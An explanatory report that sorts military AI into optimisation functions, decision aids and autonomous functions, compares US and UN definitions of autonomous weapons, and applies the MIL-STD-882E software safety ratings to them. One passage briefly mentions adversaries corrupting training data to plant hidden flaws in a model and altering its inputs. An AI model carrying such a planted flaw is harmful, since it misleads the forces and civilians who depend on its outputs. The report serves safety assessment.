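# Military AI for optimisation, decision aids and autonomy: how the safety risks differ

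## The three categories and the harms they can cause

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions or choosing an action. The harm a mistake can cause varies enormously between uses. A recruiting command might use a model to rank applicants so that staff call the most promising ones first. An air defence crew might use one to steady a radar track, the running estimate of where an aircraft is and where it is heading.

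Other software recommends targets. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports. US defence department officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Armed forces have also fielded weapons for decades that can fire without anyone approving the shot. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, lists the Phalanx gun, the Patriot missile system and the Harpy loitering munition among those that can do this under defined conditions.

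### Where the categories came from

*An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2019) divides naval AI into optimisation functions, decision aids and autonomous functions. It began as a first draft of the single AI strategy that the head of the US Navy wanted for the Navy and the Marine Corps. When the team assigned to write the strategy fell behind, CNA, a research organisation that works under contract to the Navy, offered to draft it from its own studies. CNA presented the draft in August 2019 without its usual review because time was short.

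CNA did not invent the division. Lewis and Vavrichek credit the three uses to the Office of Naval Research, which funds the Navy's science, and describe their own step as joining them to an older distinction. The Defense Science Board (2016), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, had separated autonomy "at rest", which operates virtually, in software, from autonomy "in motion", which has a presence in the physical world. Planning programs and expert advisory systems belong to the former, robots and self-driving vehicles to the latter. CNA filed optimisation functions and decision aids under "at rest" and autonomous functions under "in motion". (The draft framework misprints the definition and has "at rest" twice, which can confuse anyone who starts there.)

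A month later, Lewis (2019) adopted the categories in *AI Safety* and attached safety risks to each. Because the categories began as a list of what the Navy wanted AI for, there was little reason to expect every risk to fit within just one of them. A similar list remained in use. Inside Defense reports that Brett Vaughan, as the Navy's chief AI officer, described three "buckets" of rote tasks, autonomous systems and decision aids.

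### What belongs in each category

An **optimisation function** improves an existing process or system. The definition excludes any function that makes an independent decision about a physical action or interacts with people in real time. Lewis's examples are predicting when equipment will need maintenance, helping to identify candidates for recruitment, and improving tracking in an air defence system.

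A **decision aid**, which many sources call an AI decision support system, filters information, finds patterns or recommends a course of action, and a human then decides. The hope is that the human and the system will do better together than either would alone. Lewis gives the example of amateur chess players who, working with modest computers, beat both grandmasters and the strongest chess programs. This is encouraging, but commanders lack the perfect information that chess players have about the board.

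An **autonomous function** is one that a machine carries out without human control. The category includes navigation, logistics and the allocation of sensors or weapons, as well as autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. An autonomous function doesn't have to use force, and it doesn't have to use AI either, because a programmer can write fixed rules for it.

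CNA and the Defense Science Board define autonomy differently. The Board calls a system automated if it follows rules that permit no deviation, and autonomous only if it can compose and choose among courses of action. The Board also counts advisory software as a form of autonomy, which CNA does not. An old rule-driven missile defence mode is autonomous under CNA's definition but may not be under the Board's, so readers of Pentagon documents have to check which sense of "autonomous" the writer meant.

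### How trained models make errors

Most current AI is based on machine learning, which Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, describes as a set of techniques for detecting patterns in data and making predictions from them. In the simplest version, engineers collect many examples with known answers, such as radar returns labelled with the aircraft that produced them. The program predicts a label for each example, compares it with the correct one, and adjusts a large set of internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the engineers apply the trained model to new cases. Lewis likens the process to fitting a curve in a space with too many dimensions to picture. The model has no list of rules that an inspector could read, and it can only be as good as the examples used to train it.

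Its errors are either false positives, where it flags something that is not there, such as a threat, or false negatives, where it misses something that is. In an invented example, a model watches 1,010 aircraft, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 9 of the hostile aircraft and misses one. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 1,000 harmless aircraft, which makes 20 false positives. The model has judged 989 of the 1,010 aircraft correctly, or about 98%, yet 20 of the crew's 29 alarms, more than two thirds, are false. When real threats are rare, even a small error rate on everything else can produce more false alarms than true ones. Engineers can raise the model's threshold for an alarm, but it will then usually miss more real threats.

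Such error rates hold only while new cases resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it. A tracking model trained on peacetime traffic over open sea may do badly near a crowded coast where an enemy is jamming the radar. The software has no fault, but the test results from before deployment no longer describe how the model performs.

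### From an error to a harm

The harm an error causes depends on where it enters the targeting cycle, the process in which armed forces set goals, identify targets, carry out attacks and assess the results. Lewis complained in 2018 that public debate about AI weapons tends to ignore this larger process and to picture a machine acting alone. The complaint is fair, since each step gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. But a mistake can also pass from one step to the next. If a model mislabels a building while analysts are identifying targets, the planners and the pilot may rely on that label without ever looking at the original image.

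The human's place in the process matters just as much. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a human on the loop can only intervene to stop it. Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy ships, can work either way, as Lewis explains. In some modes it recommends an engagement (the use of a weapon against a target) and waits for an operator's approval, but in Auto Special mode it can engage without human intervention. If the operator is too busy or confused to respond, a system that needs approval won't fire, but one that doesn't need approval still can.

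Lewis names three harmful outcomes that AI could contribute to:

- **Mistaken engagements.** A force uses a weapon against the wrong people. The victims may be civilians or, in fratricide, its own or allied troops.
- **Unintended escalation.** A machine does something nobody intended, such as crossing a border, and an adversary reads it as a reason to move towards the use of force.
- **Collisions.** A vessel, vehicle or aircraft runs into another, whether military, commercial or civilian.

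Mistaken engagements and collisions have already happened with military systems. In Iraq in 2003, a US Army Patriot system misidentified a Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing, and the operator approved. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew misread the plane's altitude and identification signals. The destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a commercial ship while useful digital information about nearby traffic went unused. These cases are good evidence that people and machines can fail together in deadly ways, but they involve older automation and ordinary instruments, so they can't be used to estimate how often a modern AI system will cause similar accidents.

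Lewis's list of three outcomes is also narrow. A model that unfairly rejects a recruit does real damage, but it doesn't shoot anyone or hit anything, so recruitment screening would score close to zero if the list were applied strictly. Lewis treats bias and a lack of explanation partly as "other risks", with broad effects on the Navy, alongside the safety risks.

### How the risks add up

Lewis assigns optimisation only the general risks that come with the technology, and adds further risks to these for decision aids and for autonomy.

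| Category | General risks of AI | Failures between human and machine | Failures in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation function | Yes | | |
| Decision aid | Yes | Yes | |
| Autonomous function | Yes | | Yes |

The first general risk is bias. A model that learns from past decisions can absorb the prejudices that shaped them. Deleting race from the data may not fix this, because other facts about a person can stand in for race. Lewis worries about bias in decisions about promotion and detention as well as in targeting. He also points out that some bias is deliberate and harmless. For example, a dictation program built on the assumption that everyone is speaking English works better where that is true.

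Military AI can also be unpredictable, and its results can be hard to explain afterwards. When Google's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, its engineers could not predict its next move. This is harmless in a game, but Lewis asks what happens when a military program gives a result that nobody anticipated and an aircraft crosses a contested border because of it. He also asks, without answering, what standard of explanation a targeting decision should meet.

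The remaining general risk is tampering. An adversary might seize control of a machine, and Lewis cites the American RQ-170 drone that Iran captured in 2011. An adversary could also corrupt the training data, so that the model has a hidden flaw, or alter the model's inputs. Researchers have shown that small and sometimes imperceptible changes to an image can make a model misclassify it.

This general list omits distribution shift but should include it. Lewis and Vavrichek mention weaker performance in environments a system was not designed for, but only as a risk of autonomous functions. A model that ranks recruits can also perform worse if the applicants change, as can a model that predicts engine failures if the aircraft move from a temperate base to a desert.

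For decision aids, Lewis adds the ways a person and a machine can fail together. The operator may trust the machine too much, as in the Patriot case. Accepting a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence is usually called automation bias. The operator may also trust the machine too little and fall back on unaided judgement, which is error-prone in battle. Too much information can overwhelm the operator. The machine lacks context about what matters to the mission and what is morally acceptable, and one that learns from its users' behaviour can pick up their bad habits. Lewis puts much of this as questions for designers. He gives no rates, so the list is a guide to what to look for, not to how likely each failure is.

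Autonomous functions can fail in the field, and Lewis has stronger evidence for these harms. He uses CNA's analysis of past fratricide and civilian casualty incidents to identify common causes. In fratricide, someone on the friendly side usually knew that the target was friendly, but the information never reached the shooter. Identification equipment failed, or the shooter did not know where friendly troops were. In civilian casualty incidents, people walked into the target area at the last minute or were inside a building where surveillance could not see them. Shooters mistook ordinary behaviour for a threat, failed to wait for a better moment, or did not recognise a hospital or a surrendering soldier. Lewis also includes inadvertent escalation, when an adversary takes a machine's movement or use of force as a provocation.

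Human shooters made the mistakes in that record, so applying it to machines is an inference. The inference seems reasonable for failures caused by missing information, because a machine that has no data on a friendly patrol can make the same mistake as a soldier who hasn't been told about it. It is weaker for failures caused by impatience, because an unmanned vehicle has no life of its own to protect and can wait. Lewis includes this among his nine ways of reducing the risk of autonomy.

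In Lewis's table, all three categories share a set of risks. He adds human-machine failures only to decision aids and field failures only to autonomous functions, so the risks do not accumulate from one category to the next. The empty cells are open to some doubt. A supervisor on the loop of an autonomous weapon can trust it too much just as easily as an operator reading a recommendation can, and a commander who accepts a bad recommendation may well kill civilians nobody knew were in the building.

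### What has changed since 2019

Lewis wrote about narrow AI, meaning programs that each handle one well-defined problem and cannot adapt to even slight changes in it. He thought general AI was decades away, if it was possible at all. General-purpose models, which handle many kinds of task from plain-language instructions, have since made this account out of date.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for such models, now includes versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, and more than 1.7 million people in the department have used the platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. The Pentagon intends the ChatGPT version for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Models from the same families also run inside Maven. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes the Pentagon's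 technology chief, Emil Michael, comparing Maven users' experiences with ChatGPT and Grok.

The software has also begun to carry out chains of steps by itself. A Pentagon team working alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an AI agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes the same approach much closer to the use of force. In its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that Pentagon officials had counted 378 AI uses across the department as of February 2026. The uses that the auditors examined included both agents and automatic target recognition.

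Lewis's risks of bias, unpredictability and tampering still apply to a general-purpose model, though its unpredictability is harder to test for because nobody can list in advance everything that users will ask of it. But assessors can no longer assume, as they could in 2019, that a system has a single purpose. The same model can now tidy a supply record for one user and help another choose a target, so each use needs its own category.

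## Placing an application in a category

Even a program with a single purpose can belong in two categories. In 2018 the US Navy's crewless ship Sea Hunter made a round trip between California and Hawaii, using algorithms that follow the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. The Navy then began adapting those algorithms for the bridges of its crewed ships, after three destroyers had collided with other vessels. Sturtevant, Voth and colleagues, in *Putting Artificial Intelligence to Work*, call the new version the Operator Decision Aid. Both versions work out a safe course and speed, but Sea Hunter's sends them to the ship's controls, which makes navigation an autonomous function, while the new version gives them to an officer who can ignore them, which makes it a decision aid.

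By itself, a model only produces numbers, labels or text. It makes an independent decision about physical action only if people have connected its output to something that moves or fires and have not required anyone to approve the result. The model's capability does not determine the category. A language model that writes an excellent attack plan for a commander to read is a decision aid. Landmines contain no model, yet some people class them as autonomous weapons, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. Improving a model may reduce its mistakes, which matters when rating the risk, but does not change the application's category.

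### The questions, in order

An assessor can place most applications by following the output until it reaches a person or a machine that acts on it.

1. What does the system output? It could be a score, a forecast, a cleaner measurement, a recommendation or a command to a machine. A supplier's phrase such as "targeting support" could mean any of these, so the assessor should ask to see an actual output.
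2. Who or what receives it? If another program does, the assessor has to ask what that program does with it, and carry on to the end of the chain.
3. Must a person decide before anything moves or fires? If not, this is an autonomous function, even if a supervisor can stop it. If so, it is a decision aid when the software works with that person on the decision, and an optimisation function when it only improves a process or a measurement in the background.
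4. How long does that person have?
5. Can they check the output against another source? A second screen showing the same model's output doesn't count.

The time available and the chance to check a recommendation show how much of a safeguard the human decision is, though they do not change the application's formal category. An officer with ten minutes and clear weather can look out of the window before turning the ship. But the Navy wants its bridge aid for heavy or unfamiliar traffic, poor visibility and engineering failures, when the officer needs an answer at once and has the least chance to check it. If nobody could realistically refuse a recommendation in the time available, the assessor should note this next to the category and treat the application as cautiously as an autonomous function.

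### Direct and indirect paths to harm

Whether a person must decide matters because it determines how an error leads to harm. Blanchard and Bruun compared autonomous weapons with AI decision aids for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. An autonomous weapon matches what its sensors detect against a stored target profile. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it, and Blanchard and Bruun call this risk direct. The risk from a decision aid is indirect, because the same mistake harms nobody until a person accepts it and acts on it.

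Humans decide in advance which types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, and the weapon later selects the particular vehicle or person. With a decision aid, the user makes the particular decision. The two therefore need different safeguards. A force can limit an autonomous weapon's target types, area and duration before launch, and it can give a supervisor a way to stop the attack. For a decision aid, Blanchard and Bruun emphasise whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

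The indirect risks of decision aids can still be serious. Decision aids can help in every phase of the targeting cycle, while autonomous weapons operate only in the phase where attacks are carried out. Armed forces reportedly already use decision aids to draw up and prioritise lists of targets, and an error on such a list can reach many people who had no part in making it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that faster decisions allow more attacks before anyone discovers that civilians are present. Some experimental programmes connect a decision aid to a fire-control system so that it cues the weapon automatically. A person may still have to press the button, but there are fewer steps between an error and the resulting harm.

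SIPRI's comparison covers targeting, but the same reasoning applies to other machines. A self-driving truck that mistakes a ditch for a road will drive into the ditch. If a bridge aid recommends turning into another ship's path, the ship turns only if the officer gives the order.

Human acceptance is a weaker safeguard against errors of omission, because users can't reject what they never see. Suppose recruiting staff start at the top of a ranked list and run out of time halfway down. The applicants at the bottom lose their chance, even though the staff never accepted a judgement about them. Any software that filters information has this problem, including software that leaves a hospital off a map. An assessor who relies on human acceptance as a safeguard should therefore check what the system leaves out as well as what it shows.

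### Seven applications

Each row of the table assumes a typical arrangement, and the times are rough. Connecting an application differently or changing its approval rule could change its category.

| Application | Output | Who or what receives it | Must a person decide first? | Time and means to check | Path to harm | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit ranking | Ordered list of applicants | Recruiting staff | Yes | Days; staff can read the applications | Indirect, often by omission | Optimisation function |
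| Predictive maintenance | Forecast that a part will fail | Maintenance planners | Yes | Usually days; a technician can inspect the part | Indirect | Optimisation function |
| Radar tracker | Estimate of an aircraft's position and course | Crew displays and the combat system | Depends on the weapon's mode | Seconds to minutes; other sensors | Indirect, unless the weapon can fire without approval | Optimisation function |
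| Bridge collision-avoidance aid | Recommended course and speed | Officers on the bridge | Yes | Often minutes or less; radar and lookouts | Indirect | Decision aid |
| Target nomination | Suggested targets | Analysts and commanders | Yes | Minutes to days; separate intelligence, if there is any | Indirect | Decision aid |
| Self-navigating supply vehicle | Steering and speed commands | The vehicle's controls | No | None, unless a supervisor is watching | Direct | Autonomous function |
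| Drone that picks its own target | Command to attack | The drone's controls and warhead | No | None, unless a supervisor is watching | Direct | Autonomous function (autonomous weapon system) |

Recruit ranking is the application closest to the boundary between optimisation and decision aids. Lewis classed help with identifying recruits as optimisation, which is reasonable if the software only reorders a queue that staff work through. But if a recruiter accepts or rejects an applicant based on the score, the software is advising a human on a decision, and the assessor should class it as a decision aid.

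Maintenance software can also fall outside the optimisation category. If it cancels an inspection without human approval, it has made an independent decision about a physical job, which the definition of an optimisation function excludes.

The assessor has to trace an application's output through to its final use. The radar tracker is an optimisation function, and tracking does not include the decision to fire. But if the tracker feeds a weapon in a mode like Aegis's Auto Special, a bad track can lead directly to a missile launch, so the assessor should judge the tracker together with the weapon.

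The drone's category depends on who selects the target. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone in use in Ukraine. A human selects the target, and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack by itself, including the final strike. The drone in the table also selects its own target. The two might look identical from the ground, but American policy defines them differently.

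### The official American definitions

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override but which need no further input.

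Semi-autonomous weapon systems, by contrast, "only engage individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected" by an operator. The US Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on the weapon's sophistication. Applying them is close to asking whether a person must decide before the weapon fires.

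Some summaries still use "human operator", the 2012 wording. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had dropped "human". The change makes little practical difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gave Schneider two everyday examples. The Phalanx gun on warships is autonomous because, when too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them. A missile that homes in on radars is semi-autonomous because a pilot has judged that there is a legitimate enemy radar to attack. Partway through its flight, the missile turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises it after launch, and Horowitz says the radar might be on top of a school.

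As the missile shows, an assessor who relies only on a weapon's official label can miss how an error leads to harm. The Congressional Research Service equates semi-autonomous weapons with a "human in the loop", but that human only approves the launch and has no control over what the seeker finds. Under CNA's three categories, homing is an autonomous function inside a semi-autonomous weapon, and a homing error leads directly to harm.

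The directive is also narrower than CNA's category. It applies to armed platforms and leaves out unarmed vehicles (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). A self-navigating supply truck has an autonomous function and can injure people in a collision, but the main American policy on autonomy does not cover it.

### The dispute over changing them

A contract dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon made the definitions a public issue in 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). "Fully autonomous weapons" is not the directive's term. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in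 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, attribute the rupture partly to the difference between Anthropic's phrase and the Pentagon's.

On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement. Horowitz and Kahn were still linking to the 2023 text in mid-October, so its definitions are the ones to use for now. Some Democrats in Congress fear that the update will weaken safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

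In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the important choices are moving into the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once, although people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile. They propose defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

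This is a sensible clarification of a definition already based on what a system does. If software chooses a target and sends a drone to attack it without a person deciding in between, it makes little difference which computer made the choice. But Bondar and Mande also say that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That test is far wider, because a program that nominates targets for an analyst can lead to a kill, and so can one that schedules fuel deliveries. It would no longer distinguish direct from indirect paths, which would remove most of the reason for a separate definition of autonomous weapons.

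Horowitz and Kahn distinguish decision aids from weapon systems, a distinction that CSIS's wider test would remove. They separate the decision to begin an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of particular weapons. AI decision aids belong to the targeting process and "are not weapon systems", because humans decide whether to proceed and then pass the targets to the people who operate the weapons. Horowitz and Kahn also treat autonomy as a spectrum, which depends on how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets and on the choices of the humans who use it. A spectrum describes the technology better than a binary, but anyone working out which rules apply still needs a cut-off, and the requirement for a human decision is the clearest one available.

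That requirement may not last. In April the US military approved a revised targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. These statements can both be true because the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present. But a person who only monitors is on the loop rather than in it. If such software directed weapons, it would be an autonomous function, and Horowitz and Kahn's reason for keeping it out of the definition would no longer apply.

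Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, proposes a smaller change. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but doesn't explain how narrowly an operator must define the group. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the commander selected or are selecting their own targets. This seems the most urgent gap because it concerns the line between the two official definitions. Tan also finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps.

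International negotiators have had the same difficulty with networks. On 4 September 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari worries about what counts as a component. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, which would exclude a weather station whose data is useful to a missile battery but not needed for it to fire. The group's chair maintains that "operating together" means the same thing. Sari doubts this because in a network one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it, and their roles can change during a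 battle.

The radar tracker in the table belongs in the assessment of an autonomous weapon if its data actually goes to one, which the assessor can find out from how the force has connected its systems. This test is more workable than a broad reading, under which the tracker could be part of an autonomous weapon simply because it is able to contribute to one.

### Other ways of sorting

CNA's "decision aid" category is broad enough to include both a program that highlights vehicles in a video and one that recommends which vehicle a commander should bomb. Blanchard and Bruun separate these systems by function. A system can describe, by filtering or flagging information; predict, for example, where enemy troops will move; or recommend, by nominating a target or presenting a course of action. One system may do several of these.

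Ordering outputs as descriptions, predictions and recommendations shows how much of the analysis the software has done before a person sees the result, which the categories of optimisation, decision aids and autonomy miss. It also helps the assessor decide what to check. A user can compare a description with the original image and a prediction with what happens next. A recommendation is harder to check because it contains a judgement about what is worth doing. The order doesn't rank outputs by danger, though, because a wrong description can cause errors in every prediction and recommendation based on it.

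Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object to the habit of discussing military AI as if it were one thing. They sort by specific system and task, in four broad groups:

- decision support, which they divide into processing intelligence and nominating or recommending targets
- weapons, with separate treatment of guidance in the last stage of an attack, weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and swarms
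- support for operations, including logistics, missions and the development of new tactics
- institutional and bureaucratic work

CNA would class both Palantir's MetaConstellation and Clearview AI's facial recognition system as decision aids, but they need different assessments. MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar and other data, uses several kinds of model to extract information from it, and lets users ask questions in ordinary language. An assessor has to ask how errors pass between these parts. Clearview's system only matches faces against a database that the company says holds 10 billion images. The pressing questions are how reliably it does so and whether the company could lawfully collect the pictures. As Wood and colleagues argue, a criticism of one system may not apply to another.

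Wood and colleagues' taxonomy also covers applications that fit badly into CNA's categories. A swarm can go wrong because of how its drones act together, even if each one works properly. Software that helps to develop tactics may influence thousands of later decisions without being used to make any of them. However, Wood and colleagues describe their taxonomy as loose and incomplete, and they largely set aside the context in which people use each system. An assessor may therefore know that a program recommends targets without knowing whether the person who receives a recommendation has ten seconds or an hour to examine it.

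A category works best as the first part of a fuller description. For example, an assessor might record a tool as "a decision aid that recommends buildings as targets from drone video, for an analyst who has about 20 minutes and can see the original footage". If the analyst later loses access to the footage, the tool is still a decision aid, but its description is out of date and someone should assess it again.

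## Rating how much harm an error can do

Lewis recommended that the Navy analyse the scope and severity of each AI risk, but the three categories contain no scale for doing this. The US military has one in MIL-STD-882E, its safety standard for equipment and software. The current edition is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), amended in September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the amendments added harm to civilians to the standard's aims and definitions. The Pentagon wanted safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort an attack after launch. Hales lists no change to the rating tables. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited MIL-STD-882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May.

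The standard covers mishaps, which are events that unintentionally kill, injure or sicken people, or damage equipment, property or the environment. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. Engineers can often use records of similar parts to estimate how likely a pump or valve is to fail. The standard calls making such an estimate for a single software function "difficult at best" and rules out relying on historical data. It therefore rates software by the severity of the possible mishap and by how much control the software has over the hardware.

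### Severity, control and testing

A mishap is **catastrophic** if it could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. It is **critical** if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. It is **marginal** if it could make someone miss a day or more of work, or cost at least $100,000. Anything smaller is **negligible**. Environmental damage has a parallel scale.

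The standard then places the software in one of five control categories. The matrix on the right of the table gives a number for each combination of control category and severity. A lower number means the developer must do more analysis and testing.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything to detect a fault and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
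| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant, independent safeguards in either case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
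| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each number, which the standard calls a software criticality index, has its own minimum set of tasks. If the developer does not complete them, the programme has to record a default level of risk.

| Index | Work required | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
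| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | Not applicable |

The index shows only how much evidence the developer needs before anyone relies on the function. The standard expressly states that the index does not measure risk. A function with an index of 1 may be very safe once the developer has done the work.

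The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) explains how to assign the index. The assessor breaks the system into functions and considers whether each could fail to happen, work badly, happen out of sequence, or happen at the wrong time. The assessor gives each function the severity of its worst result, ignoring any safeguards, then chooses its control category and reads the index from the matrix. A radar tracker whose faults usually cause only harmless display errors still counts as catastrophic if a bad track could lead a crew to shoot down an airliner.

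### Why decision aids get different ratings

CNA's "decision aid" covers software in at least three of the standard's control categories. For example, in thick fog with another ship close by, an officer using the bridge collision-avoidance aid may have to turn at once on its advice. This fits the semi-autonomous category, which includes displays "requiring immediate operator entity to execute a predetermined action" to control a mishap. A collision could kill someone, so the index is 1, the same as for software that steers the ship by itself with no way to intervene.

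In clear weather, with lookouts, a separate radar and several minutes to spare, the aid could belong in category 3, which would make the index 2. If the same software only suggests a fuel-saving speed on the open ocean, the officer can ignore it without risking a collision, so it falls in the "influential" category. The severity is marginal at worst, so the index is 4.

Developers have an incentive to call every decision aid influential (category 4), since a human makes the decision. The standard's definitions leave little room for this when lives are at stake. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps, although the matrix confusingly includes a cell for category 4 and catastrophic severity. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam,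 2021) treats category 3 as the lowest available for software that provides safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard.

Target nomination doesn't fit the wording as well. The semi-autonomous category describes an operator who must act to prevent a mishap, whereas an analyst who acts on a wrong target causes one. But category 3 requires several redundant, independent safeguards. If the analyst can check a nomination against separate intelligence and another officer reviews it using different sources, the tool could reasonably be placed in category 3, with an index of 2. If everyone is looking at the same model's output, the tool does not meet that requirement, and the cautious choice is category 2, with an index of 1.

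### The problem with testing trained models

At catastrophic severity, an index of 1 differs from an index of 2 in requiring analysis of the code. Engineers can do this for ordinary software by reading it and running tests that exercise each decision in it. Nagy and Sivapragasam, who work on weapons and system safety for the Navy, argue that this is probably impossible for a trained model, because current methods can't analyse one and trying every possible input would take too long even for a small system. A developer therefore can't finish the work required for an index of 1. Under the standard, the programme manager must record a high risk, then either find the resources to complete the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

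Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend redesigning the system so that the model has less control. In their fictional example, two robots carry hazardous packages to a particular person. An image-recognition model guides each robot on the final approach, and delivery to the wrong person would be catastrophic. If the robot releases the package whenever the model finds a match, nothing else can catch a mistake. Independent checks of the recipient's identity could move the function towards category 3. This is difficult because the AI is often the only part of a system that examines the data.

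An index of 2 still requires analysis of the design. Nagy and Sivapragasam ask what this could mean for a neural network that its own developer only partly understands, a problem the redesign also leaves unsolved.

The Pentagon has known about this gap for years. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, quotes the cover letter to a 2021 draft of the next edition, MIL-STD-882F, as calling the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft was to include a separate criticality matrix for AI, which was still being developed. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group later found 62 gaps in the standard as a whole. They expected the Air Force to prepare the new edition in stages if the Pentagon approved it.

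### Estimating the number of harmful events

Another limitation of MIL-STD-882E for comparing military uses of AI is that its top severity level, "catastrophic", starts at a single death. A supply truck that could run over a pedestrian and a targeting system that could destroy an apartment block therefore get the same severity rating, and the matrix does not show how often either will happen.

A simple model can make the comparison more concrete:

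**harmful events = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × chance that an uncaught error does physical harm**

The catch rate is the share of errors that a person or another safeguard stops before anyone or anything acts on them. Suppose a system produces 1,000 target outputs, 10% of them are wrong, and half of the uncaught errors cause physical harm. The other half might, for example, lead to strikes on empty ground.

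| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 50 |

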